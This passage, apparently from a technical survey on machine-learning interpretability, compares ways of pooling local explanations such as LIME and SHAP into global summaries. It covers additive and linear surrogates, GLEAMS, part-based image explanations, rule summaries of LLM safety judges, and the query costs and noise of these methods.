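A linear surrogate gives each feature a single slope. An additive surrogate gives each feature a curve and adds up the curves:

g(x) = h₀ + h₁(x₁) + h₂(x₂) + … + h_p(x_p)

An additive surrogate can represent a risk that rises up to a certain age and then levels off, and still needs only one plot per feature. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, fitted such surrogates to neural networks by minimising the mean squared difference between the surrogate's outputs and the network's. They built the curves from smooth splines in one version and small boosted trees in the other.

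They compared these surrogates with curves made by pooling local explanations. For pooled SHAP, they averaged a feature's signed SHAP values over all inputs with the same value of that feature, such as a temperature of 10, and repeated this for each value. They did the same with the network's gradients multiplied by the feature values. The table gives fidelity as root mean squared error, so lower is better.

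| Method | Bike rentals | Loan scores | Magic (particle showers) | Pneumonia | FICO credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive surrogate, splines | 0.92 | 1.71 | 1.75 | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| Additive surrogate, trees | 0.92 | 1.74 | 1.78 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Partial dependence | 0.94 | 3.85 | 3.17 | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| Pooled SHAP | 0.96 | 4.83 | 2.15 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Pooled gradients | 1.20 | 5.93 | 2.93 | 0.43 | 0.16 |

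The direct surrogates had the lowest error on every dataset, which is expected because they minimise this error and the other methods do not. The size of the gap varied between datasets. On the loan data, the error of pooled SHAP was nearly three times as high. On the credit data, where many features have almost linear effects, the choice of method made little difference.

Pooling caused the loss in accuracy. When Tan and colleagues predicted each loan's true score from its own SHAP values, the error was 1.99, close to the network's 1.91. With the pooled curves, it was 5.10. They concluded that SHAP is good for explaining single predictions, but that analysts who want a global explanation should fit one to the model's outputs.

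They also checked that the curves reflect the network and not the researchers' expectations. They added 1 to the number of bike rentals whenever humidity was between 55 and 65, retrained the network and fitted a new surrogate. The new surrogate's humidity curve had a bump of the right height in that range.

An additive surrogate can still hide effects that reverse direction. Tan and colleagues trained a network on an artificial function with no interactions, and the surrogates' error was 0.08 or less. When they added interactions to the function, the error rose to 0.35. One interaction was the product x₁x₂, where x₁ was equally likely to be positive or negative, so its effects in the two directions cancelled and left no trace in the curve for x₂. The surrogate's curves were as misleading about x₂ as an average of local weights would have been, but the higher error indicated that they were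 missing something.

Trees can represent interactions, and *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* (Tan, Hooker and colleagues, 2023), a later version of this work, found that they were generally more faithful than additive surrogates. However, the machine learning practitioners in its user study were better able to use the additive explanations for various tasks.

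### Average slopes and fitted slopes

Averaging a feature's signed local weights is closely related to fitting a linear surrogate, and the two give the same result when the features are Gaussian.

Let X be the vector of features, with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, and let E stand for an average over the data. The least-squares coefficients for predicting the black-box output f(X) are

β = Σ⁻¹ E[(X − μ) f(X)].

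Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *φ-Table*, use the same formula for features that they have rescaled to a common spread. It holds for any distribution in which no feature is an exact linear combination of the others. For Gaussian features, a result called Stein's lemma adds that

E[(X − μ) f(X)] = Σ E[∇f(X)],

where ∇f(X) is the vector of the model's local slopes. Substituting this into the formula for β cancels Σ and leaves β = E[∇f(X)]. The fitted coefficients are the averages of the local slopes.

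The proof for one feature is short. The standard normal density p has the property p′(x) = −x p(x). If f does not grow too quickly, integration by parts gives

∫ f′(x) p(x) dx = −∫ f(x) p′(x) dx = ∫ x f(x) p(x) dx.

The left side is the average slope. The right side is the covariance of x and f(x), which equals the least-squares slope because x has a variance of 1. This is why the signed average and the slope of the fitted line were both 0.6 in the 80/20 electricity example.

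If the inputs aren't Gaussian, the average local slope can differ from the slope of a global least-squares fit. For example, if f(x) = x³ and x is uniform between −1 and 1, the local slope is 3x². Since x² averages 1/3, the average local slope is 1. The least-squares slope is E[x · x³] / E[x²] = (1/5) / (1/3) = 0.6.

The fitted slope is also an average of the local slopes, but it weights them differently. For this uniform distribution, the weight on the slope at x is proportional to 1 − x², so it is largest in the middle and falls to zero at the ends. The cubic is steepest at the ends, so its fitted slope is lower than the plain average. For a Gaussian feature, the weights match the density of the data exactly.

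The two slopes can even have opposite signs. For f(x) = x³ − 0.8x on the same interval, the average slope is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 and the fitted slope is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2. Both are correct. Increasing x slightly for every input would raise the output on average, but the best-fitting straight line slopes down because the function falls through the middle of the range and rises only near the ends.

LIME's weights should be close to slopes when the kernel is narrow and the features are unbinned. A signed average of them therefore has no advantage over a linear fit when the features are Gaussian, and it comes without a fidelity score. An analyst can calculate one by using the averages as the coefficients of a linear model. In the cubic example, a line with the average slope of 1 explains 47 per cent of the variance in the outputs, while the fitted line explains 84 per cent.

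A linear fit cannot, however, reproduce an average of absolute weights. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are independent standard normal features and the model returns x₁² − 1 + 0.5x₂. The mean absolute SHAP value is 0.97 for x₁ and 0.40 for x₂, but the linear coefficients are 0 and 0.5. Kim and colleagues used a function of this form to prove the general result that a feature can have high SHAP importance but no linear direction.

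To build their φ-table, they choose the top features by mean absolute SHAP and fit a linear surrogate to the black-box outputs on those features. The table lists each feature's importance and coefficient side by side, along with the surrogate's R² and a measure of how much the coefficients change when the analyst resamples the data. In the example above, the R² would be only 0.11, so the reader would know not to treat the coefficients as a summary of the model.

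The table's confidence intervals and p-values need more careful interpretation. With enough inputs, the coefficient of x₂ would have a tiny p-value even though the surrogate misses 89 per cent of the variance, because a small p-value is only evidence that the fitted line has a nonzero slope. Kim and colleagues also point out that the intervals don't account for the features having first been chosen by their SHAP values.

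### One linear model against 500 local ones

A single sparse linear model had a lower held-out loss on the Adult data than the full set of local surrogates from which *ExplainReduce* chose its proxies. Seppäläinen and colleagues report the same result on some other datasets. But the linear model came within the error tolerance for only about 60 per cent of the data points, and both the full and reduced sets of local surrogates covered more of them.

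One surrogate can have a lower average loss than another and also lower coverage, which is the share of inputs where the error is within a set tolerance. Suppose the tolerance is 0.1. A global model with an error of 0.05 on 60 per cent of inputs and 0.15 on the rest has an average error of 0.09 and covers 60 per cent. A set of local models with an error of 0.01 on 90 per cent of inputs and 0.95 on the rest has a higher average error, about 0.10, but covers 90 per cent. Someone who wants to reproduce most predictions closely would prefer the local set, while someone who can't tolerate a large mistake would prefer the global model.

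This may not be the whole explanation, because the two results come from different data. The researchers measured coverage on the training inputs, where the local surrogates also had the lower loss and where matching each input to its best surrogate inflates the figures. The single model had the lower loss on held-out inputs.

The result shows that 500 local surrogates don't always beat a plain linear model, so an analyst should include such a model in any comparison. It does not show that global surrogates are generally better, since the local sets did better on other datasets.

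### GLEAMS: one surrogate for both purposes

An analyst doesn't have to choose between a global surrogate and local explanations. Visani, Stanzione and Garreau (2024), in *GLEAMS*, fit one surrogate made of linear pieces and take both kinds of explanation from it:

1. Spread points evenly over the whole range of every feature and label them with the black-box model.
2. Fit a linear model to all the points. If its R² is above 0.95, stop.
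3. Otherwise, look for the feature and threshold where the linear model's errors change most systematically, split the points there, and repeat for each half until the fit is good enough or too few points remain.

To explain one input, the analyst finds the region that contains it and reads off that region's coefficients. This needs no new queries to the black-box model, and unlike with LIME, the boundaries of the region show exactly how far the explanation applies. For the whole model, each feature's importance is the average of its absolute coefficients, weighted by the volume of each region:

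I_j = Σ_R (volume of R / total volume) · |β_j in R|

The design resembles LIME-SUP, the supervised partitioning method, except that the points cover the possible inputs evenly instead of following the data. The importance score therefore weights each region by its volume, not by how many people fall in it. Suppose incomes range from 0 to £1 million, 99 per cent of people earn under £100,000, and the model uses income only above that level, with a coefficient of 1. The upper region takes up 90 per cent of the volume, so income scores 0.9, whereas an average over people would give 0.01. Volume weighting suits an engineer who wants to know how a model could behave anywhere in its range, but it's a poor guide to how the model behaves on actual applicants.

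GLEAMS almost perfectly recovered two artificial functions made of linear pieces with rectangular boundaries. On real data, Visani and colleagues tested whether the features with the largest local weights also changed the prediction most when their values varied within a region, but they did not report the surrogate's fidelity. The table shows the rank correlations from this test for a neural network, where higher is better.

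| Dataset | LIME | SHAP | Partial dependence | GLEAMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine quality | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| House prices | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.83 | −0.19 |
| Parkinson's symptoms | 0.26 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.01 |

GLEAMS beat LIME and SHAP on the wine data but failed on the other two datasets, which have more features. Visani and colleagues also trained models to use only some of the features and checked how many of these each method ranked at the top. GLEAMS found 50 to 77 per cent, against 74 to 89 per cent for LIME and 69 to 100 per cent for SHAP. They describe GLEAMS as on a par with existing methods, which seems to overstate its results.

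They blame the number of features and expect that more sample points would help. This is plausible, but the number of points needed may grow very quickly. Splitting each of 20 features once produces over a million regions, and each region needs enough points for its own regression. GLEAMS also assumes that every feature is continuous, so it has no proper way to split the electricity data by home type.

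### Scoring features by the loss

Permutation importance and SAGE need no surrogate, because they score features by their effect on the model's loss, meaning its error against the true labels. For permutation importance, the analyst shuffles one column of the data, runs the model again and records how much the loss increases. SAGE uses the Shapley formula instead. Opposite effects do not cancel in these scores. If the two kinds of home in the electricity example are equally common and the model's predictions are perfect, shuffling either temperature or home type raises the mean squared error from 0 to 2, although a linear surrogate would give both a coefficient of zero. But the scores don't show the direction of an effect, and they require true labels. They can also miss a feature that changes many predictions without making them more or less accurate, which could be what an auditor is looking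 for. Like SHAP, permutation importance relies on unrealistic combinations of values, since shuffling one column breaks its links with the others.

### Which approach for which question?

| Question | Approach | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Can a short set of rules, or one curve per feature, stand in for the model? | Global surrogate | Held-out fidelity, compared with a constant prediction |
| How would the outputs change on average if a feature rose slightly for everyone? | Signed average of local slopes | The spread of the slopes |
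| Which features change the predictions, in either direction? | Mean absolute local weights or SHAP values | Plots of the individual values |
| Which features does the model's accuracy depend on? | Permutation importance or SAGE | Correlated features and reliable labels |
| How does the model's behaviour differ between regions? | Proxy set, LIME-SUP or GLEAMS | Held-out fidelity, and whether a person can describe the regions |
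| What does a suspicious feature look like in real cases? | Submodular pick | Whether the picks show the feature's effect in both directions |

An analyst with no specific question yet can start by fitting a linear model, an additive model and a small tree to the same outputs and comparing their held-out fidelity. If the linear model does about as well as the other two, one slope per feature is probably enough. If the additive model does much better than the linear one, the effects are curved. If the tree does much better than the additive model, features probably interact, and a single pooled score per feature is likely to mislead.

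The surrogate's mistakes also show where local explanations would be most useful. *Context-Adaptive Inference* recommends reporting where local and global explanations disagree and flagging the regions where the global surrogate is unreliable. For the XGBoost income model, that means looking at the 8 per cent of people for whom the surrogate tree and the model give different predictions. Running LIME on a sample of them would take far less work than explaining every prediction.

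## How are explanations combined when inputs share no fixed features?

Every pooling rule adds or averages the entries in one column of the explanation matrix, which makes sense only if the column represents the same feature in every row. In a table of loan applications, for example, one column represents income for every applicant, though the effect of income may differ between them. *CFIRE* (2025), which combines local explanations of a classifier into rules, also needs shared features. Each condition in its rules requires a numbered feature to lie between two values, so every input must have that feature.

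Explanations of inputs that share no columns have no common features to add up. Even when inputs do share columns, LIME's sampling noise makes their explanations hard to combine, as *Beyond Feature Importance* (2026) notes in a comparison of ways to describe clusters of data.

Words are an intermediate case. A word can occur in many reviews, so it can have a column, but its effect can depend on the words around it, as with "plot" in the film reviews.

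Inputs share even fewer features when the units are longer. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) argues that deleting single tokens (words or pieces of words) from generated text breaks its syntax, and adapts LIME to work on whole sentences. *LIME-LLM* (2026) probes a model with fluent rewritten text. Both aim to improve individual explanations. But the same sentence seldom occurs in two texts, so almost every column in a matrix of sentence weights would have a single entry.

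LIME cuts each photograph into patches of similar pixels, so the same patch number can refer to different things in different photographs. If patch 12 is snow in one photograph and an ear in another, averaging their explanations by patch number would combine unrelated features. Ahern and colleagues could pool explanations by pixel only because handwritten digits sit in the same place in every image.

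Submodular pick would not work as intended if every patch in every photograph had its own column. No two explanations would share a feature, so showing one would never reduce the gain from showing another. The greedy loop would take the photographs with the highest total scores, and ten photographs of wolves on snow could use up the whole budget.

Ribeiro and colleagues wrote in 2016 that an importance score for images must measure something comparable across patches. They suggested colour histograms but left the pick step for images to future work. Colour alone would be a crude solution, since snow, an overcast sky and a white dog have similar histograms. Later methods translate words or patches into a shared vocabulary, such as object parts or concepts.

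### Pooling words by what a phrase is doing

Yuan and colleagues keep words as the features but pool them separately for each dialogue act, such as "inform, hotel, area" for a customer who states where a hotel should be. They leave out the value, for example "west", so that messages about different places fall under the same act. The procedure for their chatbot detector, EMMM, has an offline part (steps 1 to 4) and an online part:

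1. Extract the acts in every customer message, using a trained model for hotel dialogues and a language model for travel dialogues.
2. Match the words in each message to its acts by comparing their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning.
3. Score each word with Faith-SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, and average the scores of neighbouring words to score phrases.
4. Pool the scores for each act and each class ("AI" or "human"), and store the top phrases.
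5. When a new message arrives, look up its acts, add up the scores of their stored phrases, and show the result as a word cloud.

In one example, when a customer stated travel needs, phrases such as "any options?" and "any recommendations?" pointed to a chatbot, while mentions of a wife or friends pointed to a human. A single list for the whole dataset would mix these with phrases from bookings, greetings and everything else.

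Pooling by act beat global pooling in every comparison on the removal test described earlier. Scores were lower for messages the detector classified as human. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of human wording, so the top 20 words overlap less with any one message.

Part of the advantage may have little to do with context, because a list for the acts in a message is more likely to contain words that occur in that message, and only those words can affect the test. Pooling by act could therefore do better even if every word had the same effect under every act. Showing that context changes a word's effect would require comparing the word's average score between acts. The result does support Yuan and colleagues' more modest aim of finding global patterns relevant to the message at hand.

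The matching step can also go wrong. It compares a word with each act in the message and assigns the word to every act whose similarity score falls in the top tenth of the range of that word's scores. The best match always qualifies, so every word gets an act, even "hi". If a message has only one act, all its words are assigned to that act. Yuan and colleagues do not report how often the matches are right.

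Using the acts alone as columns would have made messages fully comparable, but the explanations would have missed most of what the detector uses, which is in the wording. A detector that saw only the acts in a single message had a macro-F1 score (the F1 measure averaged over the two classes) of 0.64 on hotel dialogues, compared with 0.92 for one that saw the words.

Thirteen people each compared EMMM's explanation reports with a plain list of scored words and acts for four messages. They preferred the reports in 69 per cent of the 52 answers. The reports also explained the prediction in sentences, so the survey cannot show whether the pooled phrases contributed to this preference.

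### Translating image patches into object parts

Rathore and Tadepalli (2025), in *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence*, give patches names. People label the parts in a small gallery of images, and an algorithm copies the labels to the rest. For a dataset of 11,788 bird photographs, they labelled a random 15 per cent of each species, or roughly 1,770 images, with parts such as head, beak, wings and tail. The method then works as follows:

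1. Cut each unlabelled photograph into patches.
2. Find a gallery image that looks similar, ideally with the animal in the same pose.
3. Match the centre of each patch to a point in the gallery image, and copy the part label found there. The matching compares features from several layers of a neural network and favours matches that shift in a consistent direction.
4. Search for minimal sufficient explanations. Each is a set of patches that keeps at least 90 per cent of the model's original score for the class when the rest of the image is blurred, and from which no patch can be dropped. One photograph may have several.
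5. Replace the patches with their part names, so that an explanation becomes, for example, "head, wing and beak".
6. Choose the part list that explains the most photographs, then the one that explains the most of those remaining, and so on until the lists cover them all.

Step 6 is a greedy search like the one in submodular pick, but it covers photographs instead of features. It produces a short list of alternatives, such as "head and wing, or else beak". Steps 4 to 6 use no local surrogate, because a minimal sufficient explanation is a set of patches without weights.

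Rathore and Tadepalli tested the label copying on a dataset of 158 classes whose images all had part labels. On average, 84.28 per cent of patches got the correct label. Among the classes they list, accuracy ranged from 84 per cent for a walker hound to 95 per cent for a sports car. If an explanation contains three patches and errors are independent, all three labels would be right about 60 per cent of the time (0.8428³).

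Random matching errors should mostly produce rare part lists, which lengthen the summary but are easy to recognise as odd. Systematic errors are more dangerous. If the matching regularly labels beaks as heads, "head" will become a common explanation, and the summary will be wrong even though it looks tidy.

Rathore and Tadepalli built the summaries from 70 per cent of the images in each class and tested how many of the remaining images the summaries covered. They also tried rules about position, such as "head above body". In one illustration, "head and body" covers 19 per cent of images while "head above body" covers 54 per cent, because the positional rule also applies to explanations that contain other parts, such as the tail. On the bird and car datasets the positional rules covered more images than the part lists, but on ImageNet they covered fewer.

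A rule can have high coverage but low fidelity. The rule "head and wing", for example, might cover every albatross and every gull, and so could not predict which of the two the model will choose. Rathore and Tadepalli say that their summaries are not surrogate models, because one explanation may hold for several classes. They also removed relations that involve the background, which they say give no meaningful insight. That could be the wrong choice for an auditor, because a model may rely on the background, as the classifier in the wolf and husky experiment did.

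### Asking questions of a database of explanations

Once explanations use shared names, an analyst can also store them in a database and pool only the ones relevant to a question. *GLARE* (Vasu and Mangannavar, 2026) does this for a network that classifies photographs of scenes. Its database holds explanations that mark which of 150 named objects were important for each prediction. A fine-tuned language model with nine billion parameters turns a question in English into a database query, and a second one turns the result into a sentence.

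On 500 new questions of the types it was trained on, the system returned the correct result 95.2 per cent of the time, compared with 74.4 per cent for hand-written matching rules. It was correct on 45.1 per cent of unfamiliar wordings of those questions, with 12 per cent correct for informal questions and none for the seven with a double negative. On questions that needed a kind of query not included in its training, it was correct 19.5 per cent of the time.

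Almost all of the failed queries still ran. Vasu and Mangannavar call this graceful degradation, since the system falls back on the closest known query. But an error message would be safer, because the user gets a fluent answer to a different question, with percentages and example photographs, and has no obvious way to notice.

Even correct answers need careful reading. According to one, sculptures in living rooms appear most often with walls (80 per cent) and then with sofas (60 per cent), but these figures represent 12 and 9 of only 15 images. The answer also reads like a fact about living rooms, although the database is meant to describe what the classifier relies on.

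### Merging explanations of a language model used as a judge

Developers increasingly use one language model to judge the output of another, for example to flag harmful requests. *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues, 2025) summarises such a judge as a list of rules. Its method is the clearest case of combining LIME explanations without pooling weights.

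The first algorithm, CLoVE, explains a single decision, such as the judge wrongly flagging a question about how to cut the heads off fish for cooking.

1. A separate language model proposes concepts that would support each possible decision. For "harmful" these include cutting off heads, and for "harmless" a culinary context.
2. LIME finds the words that matter most for each decision, such as "cut off" for harmful and "fish" and "cooking" for harmless.
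3. Another language model drops any concept that LIME's words do not support.
4. The remaining concepts form an explanation: harmful because of the cutting off of heads, despite the culinary context.

LIME's words serve only as a filter. The method discards the size of each weight after step 2 and uses concepts, not words, as the shared features.

The second algorithm, GloVE, merges these explanations. It builds a graph with a node for each concept and arrows between concepts from the same explanation. It then repeatedly groups similar concepts that support the same decision, asks a language model for several candidate labels, and uses a tool called FactReasoner to estimate the probability that each concept in the group implies each label. The label implied by the most concepts replaces those concepts and inherits their arrows. At the end, each node becomes a rule of the form "harmful if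 A, despite B or C".

Gajcin and colleagues prove that merging preserves the arrows and that the final concepts keep a minimum degree of support from the original ones, though this minimum shrinks with every round. With a threshold of 0.9, for example, five rounds multiply it by 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. Preserving the arrows can also extend a rule to cases that the original explanations didn't cover. If "making a weapon" (in a video game) and "cutting off heads" (in a kitchen) merge into "violent acts", the new rule applies to violent acts in either context, including making a weapon in a kitchen.

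The rules were tested on seven datasets of harmful and harmless requests, with two judges, and compared with GELPE, an earlier method that fits a decision tree to locally important words. The table shows how often each set of rules agreed with the judge on the datasets where the two methods differed most clearly and least clearly.

| Judge | Dataset | GloVE, agreement | GELPE, agreement | GloVE, F1 | GELPE, F1 |
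|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | HarmBench | 0.98 | 0.34 | 1.00 | 0.15 |
| Granite Guardian | BeaverTails | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| LlamaGuard | SafeRLHF | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| LlamaGuard | OpenAIMod | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| LlamaGuard | XSTest | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.08 |

For Granite Guardian, GloVE matched or beat GELPE on every dataset. For LlamaGuard, GELPE agreed with the judge slightly more often on five of the seven datasets. But GELPE's very low F1 scores on some of them suggest that it gave nearly every input the same answer, which can produce decent agreement when that answer is common.

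Gajcin and colleagues also tested GloVE's rules by pasting unrelated text around the requests in OpenAIMod. The accuracy of the judge, Granite Guardian, fell by 29 percentage points, while that of the rules rose by 4. This is a weakness in the rules as a description of the judge, because they leave out a serious flaw, although Gajcin and colleagues present their robustness as a strength.

Eighteen colleagues then used either GloVE's or GELPE's rules to predict a judge's decisions on ten prompts from XSTest. They were right 60 per cent of the time with GloVE and 58 per cent with GELPE, which was not a significant difference. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. GloVE's rules agreed with the two judges on only 74 and 60 per cent of XSTest, so even a reader who applied them perfectly could not have done much better. Participants rated GloVE's rules as more useful (p = 0.04), but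 Gajcin and colleagues acknowledge that people struggled to understand them.

### What each translation step can get wrong

| Method | Local explanation | Is it a local surrogate? | Shared units | Where the units come from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Shapley-based word scores | No | Words within one dialogue act | Models that extract acts and match words to them |
| Rathore and Tadepalli | Minimal sets of patches | No | Object parts | A hand-labelled gallery and an algorithm that copies its labels |
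| Vasu and Mangannavar | Objects marked as important | No | Named objects | The object vocabulary of the dataset |
| Gajcin and colleagues | LIME's top words and proposed concepts | Partly | Concepts | Language models |

The other methods could also start with LIME. For images, an analyst could run LIME on each photograph and add up the signed weights of all patches labelled "wing". The sum is the surrogate's estimate of the effect of removing the wings. Doing the same for heads and beaks would give a table with one row per photograph and one column per part, which both submodular pick and the pooling rules could use. None of these four papers tests this, and 2026 work on LIME for language models seems to focus on single explanations.

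The translation errors vary in severity. If EMMM matches a word to the wrong act, the word ends up on the wrong list, but the detector still responded to it. A wrong part label is worse because it changes the meaning of the explanation. A language model can make a still worse error by adding a concept that played no role in the decision.

GloVE's checks reduce this last risk but don't remove it. Gajcin and colleagues describe the verified concepts as causally sufficient to flip a decision, but the procedure never tests this by changing a concept and rerunning the judge. LIME does test the words by deleting them, but the verifier then only uses a language model to check whether "cut off" supports "distressing imagery". The judge might react to the phrase "cut off" wherever it occurs, including in a question about a phone line, and the explanation would look the same.

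Without FactReasoner to check the labels that the language model proposes, agreement with Granite Guardian on the AgentHarm dataset fell from 0.88 to 0.05, so unchecked labels are often poor. But on XSTest, agreement with LlamaGuard was higher without the check (0.69) than with it (0.57). The full method's agreement with Granite Guardian on OpenAIMod was 0.83 in the main test and 0.74 in this one, so the summary apparently changes noticeably from run to run.

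A fixed vocabulary causes another kind of error, because the method can describe inputs only with the concepts in that vocabulary. *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026) explains CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and summarises a class by averaging the strength of each concept over a random set of its images. For caterpillars, the top concepts include "a lettuce" and "a long, thin, orange root". The averages don't show whether the model is responding to the leaves around the caterpillar or whether these phrases are just the nearest available descriptions of something long and colourful.

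An analyst can check a translation step on its own by comparing a sample of its labels with labels made by hand, as Rathore and Tadepalli did. This catches wrong labels but not missing ones. Ribeiro and colleagues gave the example of a model that classifies sepia-toned photographs as retro. The presence or absence of patches cannot explain that model, so labeling the patches would not help.

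## How many local explanations are needed, and what do they cost?

Almost all of the computation for a combined explanation goes into querying the black-box model. LIME makes 5,000 queries per explanation by default, so explaining 10,000 inputs takes 50 million queries. Ribeiro and colleagues could explain one prediction of a random forest with 1,000 trees in under 3 seconds on a laptop, so 10,000 explanations would take up to about 8 hours. Explaining one prediction of Inception, a neural network that classifies images, took them around 10 minutes, so 10,000 photographs would take about 69 days.

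These timings are from 2016 and were measured without parallel processing. Faster hardware cuts the time but not the number of queries, which matters to anyone who pays per query. At a tenth of a penny per query, 50 million queries cost £50,000. A global surrogate trained on the same 10,000 inputs needs one query per input, which costs £10.

### Starting from fewer explanations

Seppäläinen and colleagues tested in *ExplainReduce* how many local surrogates an analyst must fit before choosing a small proxy set. They chose proxies from random subsets of different sizes, drawn from a full set of surrogates, and measured the loss on held-out inputs. The loss fell quickly as the subsets grew and then levelled off, often at about the loss of the full set, so they made 500 surrogates the default. Fitting 500 surrogates with LIME takes 2.5 million queries, or about 25 minutes at the random forest's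 speed.

Beyond that point, larger starting sets still tended to give a somewhat lower loss across the twelve datasets, with five proxies each.

An average loss is also insensitive to rare behaviour, so it would level off even if the sample missed that behaviour entirely. If the model treats one input in a thousand differently, a random sample of 500 will contain no such input about 61 per cent of the time (0.999⁵⁰⁰). Five hundred is therefore a sensible default for finding a few surrogates that predict well, but not for finding unusual cases.

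### How many inputs a pooled score needs

The error from explaining only some of the inputs falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number explained. *Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression* (Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual rule of thumb that a relative error of 10 per cent takes 100 inputs and an error of 1 per cent takes 10,000.

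That rule assumes that the standard deviation of the values is about equal to their mean. The feature described earlier, with a weight of 10 for 1 per cent of inputs and 0 for the rest, has a mean absolute weight of 0.1 but a standard deviation of about 1. With 500 inputs, its score has a standard error of 0.045, almost half the score itself. A sample of 100 inputs misses the effect 37 per cent of the time.

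To rank two features, the analyst needs enough inputs to tell their scores apart. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, give a formula for the approximate number:

n = (z / gap)² · (σ₁² + σ₂²)

Here gap is the difference between the two average scores, σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the individual scores, and z is 1.96 for a 5 per cent error rate. If two features have average scores of 0.12 and 0.10, and both standard deviations are 0.15, the analyst needs about 430 inputs. If the second average were 0.11, the analyst would need about 1,730. A few hundred explanations may therefore be enough to rank the top features, while features with similar scores further down need thousands.

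Choosing the sample more carefully can make the explanations more accurate. Baniecki and colleagues use kernel thinning, an algorithm that picks a small subset whose distribution closely matches that of the full data. On five datasets, the errors in SHAP and SAGE values were 20 to 45 per cent lower than with random samples of the same size. Random sampling typically needed two to three times as many model evaluations to reach the same accuracy.

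Most of this gain came from thinning the background data, the rows that supply values for the features SHAP treats as missing. LIME for text has no such rows, so an analyst could thin only the set of inputs to explain. When Baniecki and colleagues also thinned that set for SAGE, the advantage over random sampling was smaller on average.

### Speeding up a pooled word list

Mor and colleagues took a different approach, because someone who wants the 20 most influential words does not need an exact score for every word. They worked with Anchor, not LIME. The published Anchor code took almost two days on 10,000 documents, and more than an hour even after they had optimised it. They then made several further changes:

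- The algorithm keeps a running list of the best 20 words, which the user can read before the run ends. It starts with the documents that the classifier is most confident about, although other orders gave similar results.
- It skips a word if even the best possible results in the remaining documents could not lift it onto the list. This saved 30 to 40 per cent of the running time.
- Anchor tests a word by replacing the other words with suggestions from a language model. Choosing from 50 suggestions instead of 500 saved time and consistently improved the list.
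- It accepts less certainty about whether a word is an anchor in any one document. This usually improved both speed and quality, apparently because pooling makes up for some of the individual mistakes.
- It lowers the threshold for words that have often been anchors in earlier documents. This harmed quality more than any other change.

They also dropped stop words and words that occur fewer than five times. The changes made the computation up to 30 times faster, and the faster versions generally shared about 80 per cent of their top 20 words with the slower one. Using all the changes together was fastest but usually lowered the score on the word-removal test. The running times were measured on a server with eight GPUs, using documents of at most 200 characters, and they grow linearly with the length limit.

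Mor and colleagues left other local methods to future work, and not all of the savings would carry over to LIME. Anchor tests each word separately, so skipping a word saves all its queries. LIME estimates every word's weight from the same 5,000 queries, so it saves queries only if it can skip the whole document. The running list should work equally well with LIME.

### Noise that more inputs do not remove

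LIME's weights also contain noise from the random perturbations, which *OptiLIME* (2020) identifies as the main source of LIME's instability. The noise in a signed average shrinks as the analyst explains more inputs, because errors in opposite directions cancel. Errors don't cancel this way in an average of absolute values, which discards the weights' signs.

Suppose a feature has a true weight of 0 at every input, and its estimates are normally distributed with standard deviation s. Its mean absolute weight settles near

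s · √(2/π) ≈ 0.80s.

If s is 0.10, the irrelevant feature scores 0.08 and outranks a feature whose weight is reliably 0.05. With 10,000 inputs, the standard error of the 0.08 is only 0.0006, but the ranking is still wrong. A significance test does not correct it either. By Goldwasser and Hooker's formula, about 16 inputs are enough to confirm that the irrelevant feature ranks higher, because the formula compares averages of the noisy scores, not the true weights.

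The ranking is less likely to be wrong when the noise is the same for both features. If the second feature's estimates also had a standard deviation of 0.10, it would score 0.090 and still rank above the irrelevant one, though the gap would shrink from 0.05 to 0.01. Errors are most likely when some weights are noisier than others. In tabular data, this probably happens with rare categories, since few perturbed copies contain them.

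LIME's feature selection can make the problem worse. Suppose the irrelevant feature enters an explanation only when its estimated weight is above 0.10 or below −0.10, which happens 32 per cent of the time. The rule that divides by the number of non-zero weights then gives an average absolute weight of 0.15, almost twice as high as before. Averaging over all inputs, with zeros where the feature is left out, gives 0.05.

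There is some evidence of this inflation. *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) compared explanation methods on synthetic datasets with known answers. LIME and another local surrogate method correctly gave similar importance to two features that mattered equally, but both overestimated the importance of features that did not matter. Sampling noise or a poor linear fit could explain the overestimates.

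Noise can also look like sign cancellation, because it gives an irrelevant feature a signed average near zero and a sizeable mean absolute weight, just like "plot" in the film reviews. To tell them apart, the analyst can explain some inputs again with a different random seed. A real effect will mostly keep its sign at each input, while noise will change sign about half the time.

### Reducing the noise

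The most direct remedy is to use more queries per explanation. Once there are enough queries, quadrupling them roughly halves the noise, and therefore the score of an irrelevant feature. If the total number of queries is fixed, this means explaining fewer inputs. The table shows three ways to divide 50 million queries, assuming that the absolute weights of a relevant feature have a standard deviation of 0.2 across inputs.

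| Queries per explanation | Inputs explained | Noise in each weight (s) | Score of an irrelevant feature | Standard error for the relevant feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.002 |
| 20,000 | 2,500 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.004 |
| 80,000 | 625 | 0.025 | 0.02 | 0.008 |

In this example, the default of 5,000 queries is a poor use of the budget. In the second row, the irrelevant feature ranks below the one with a weight of 0.05, and the larger standard error is still small.

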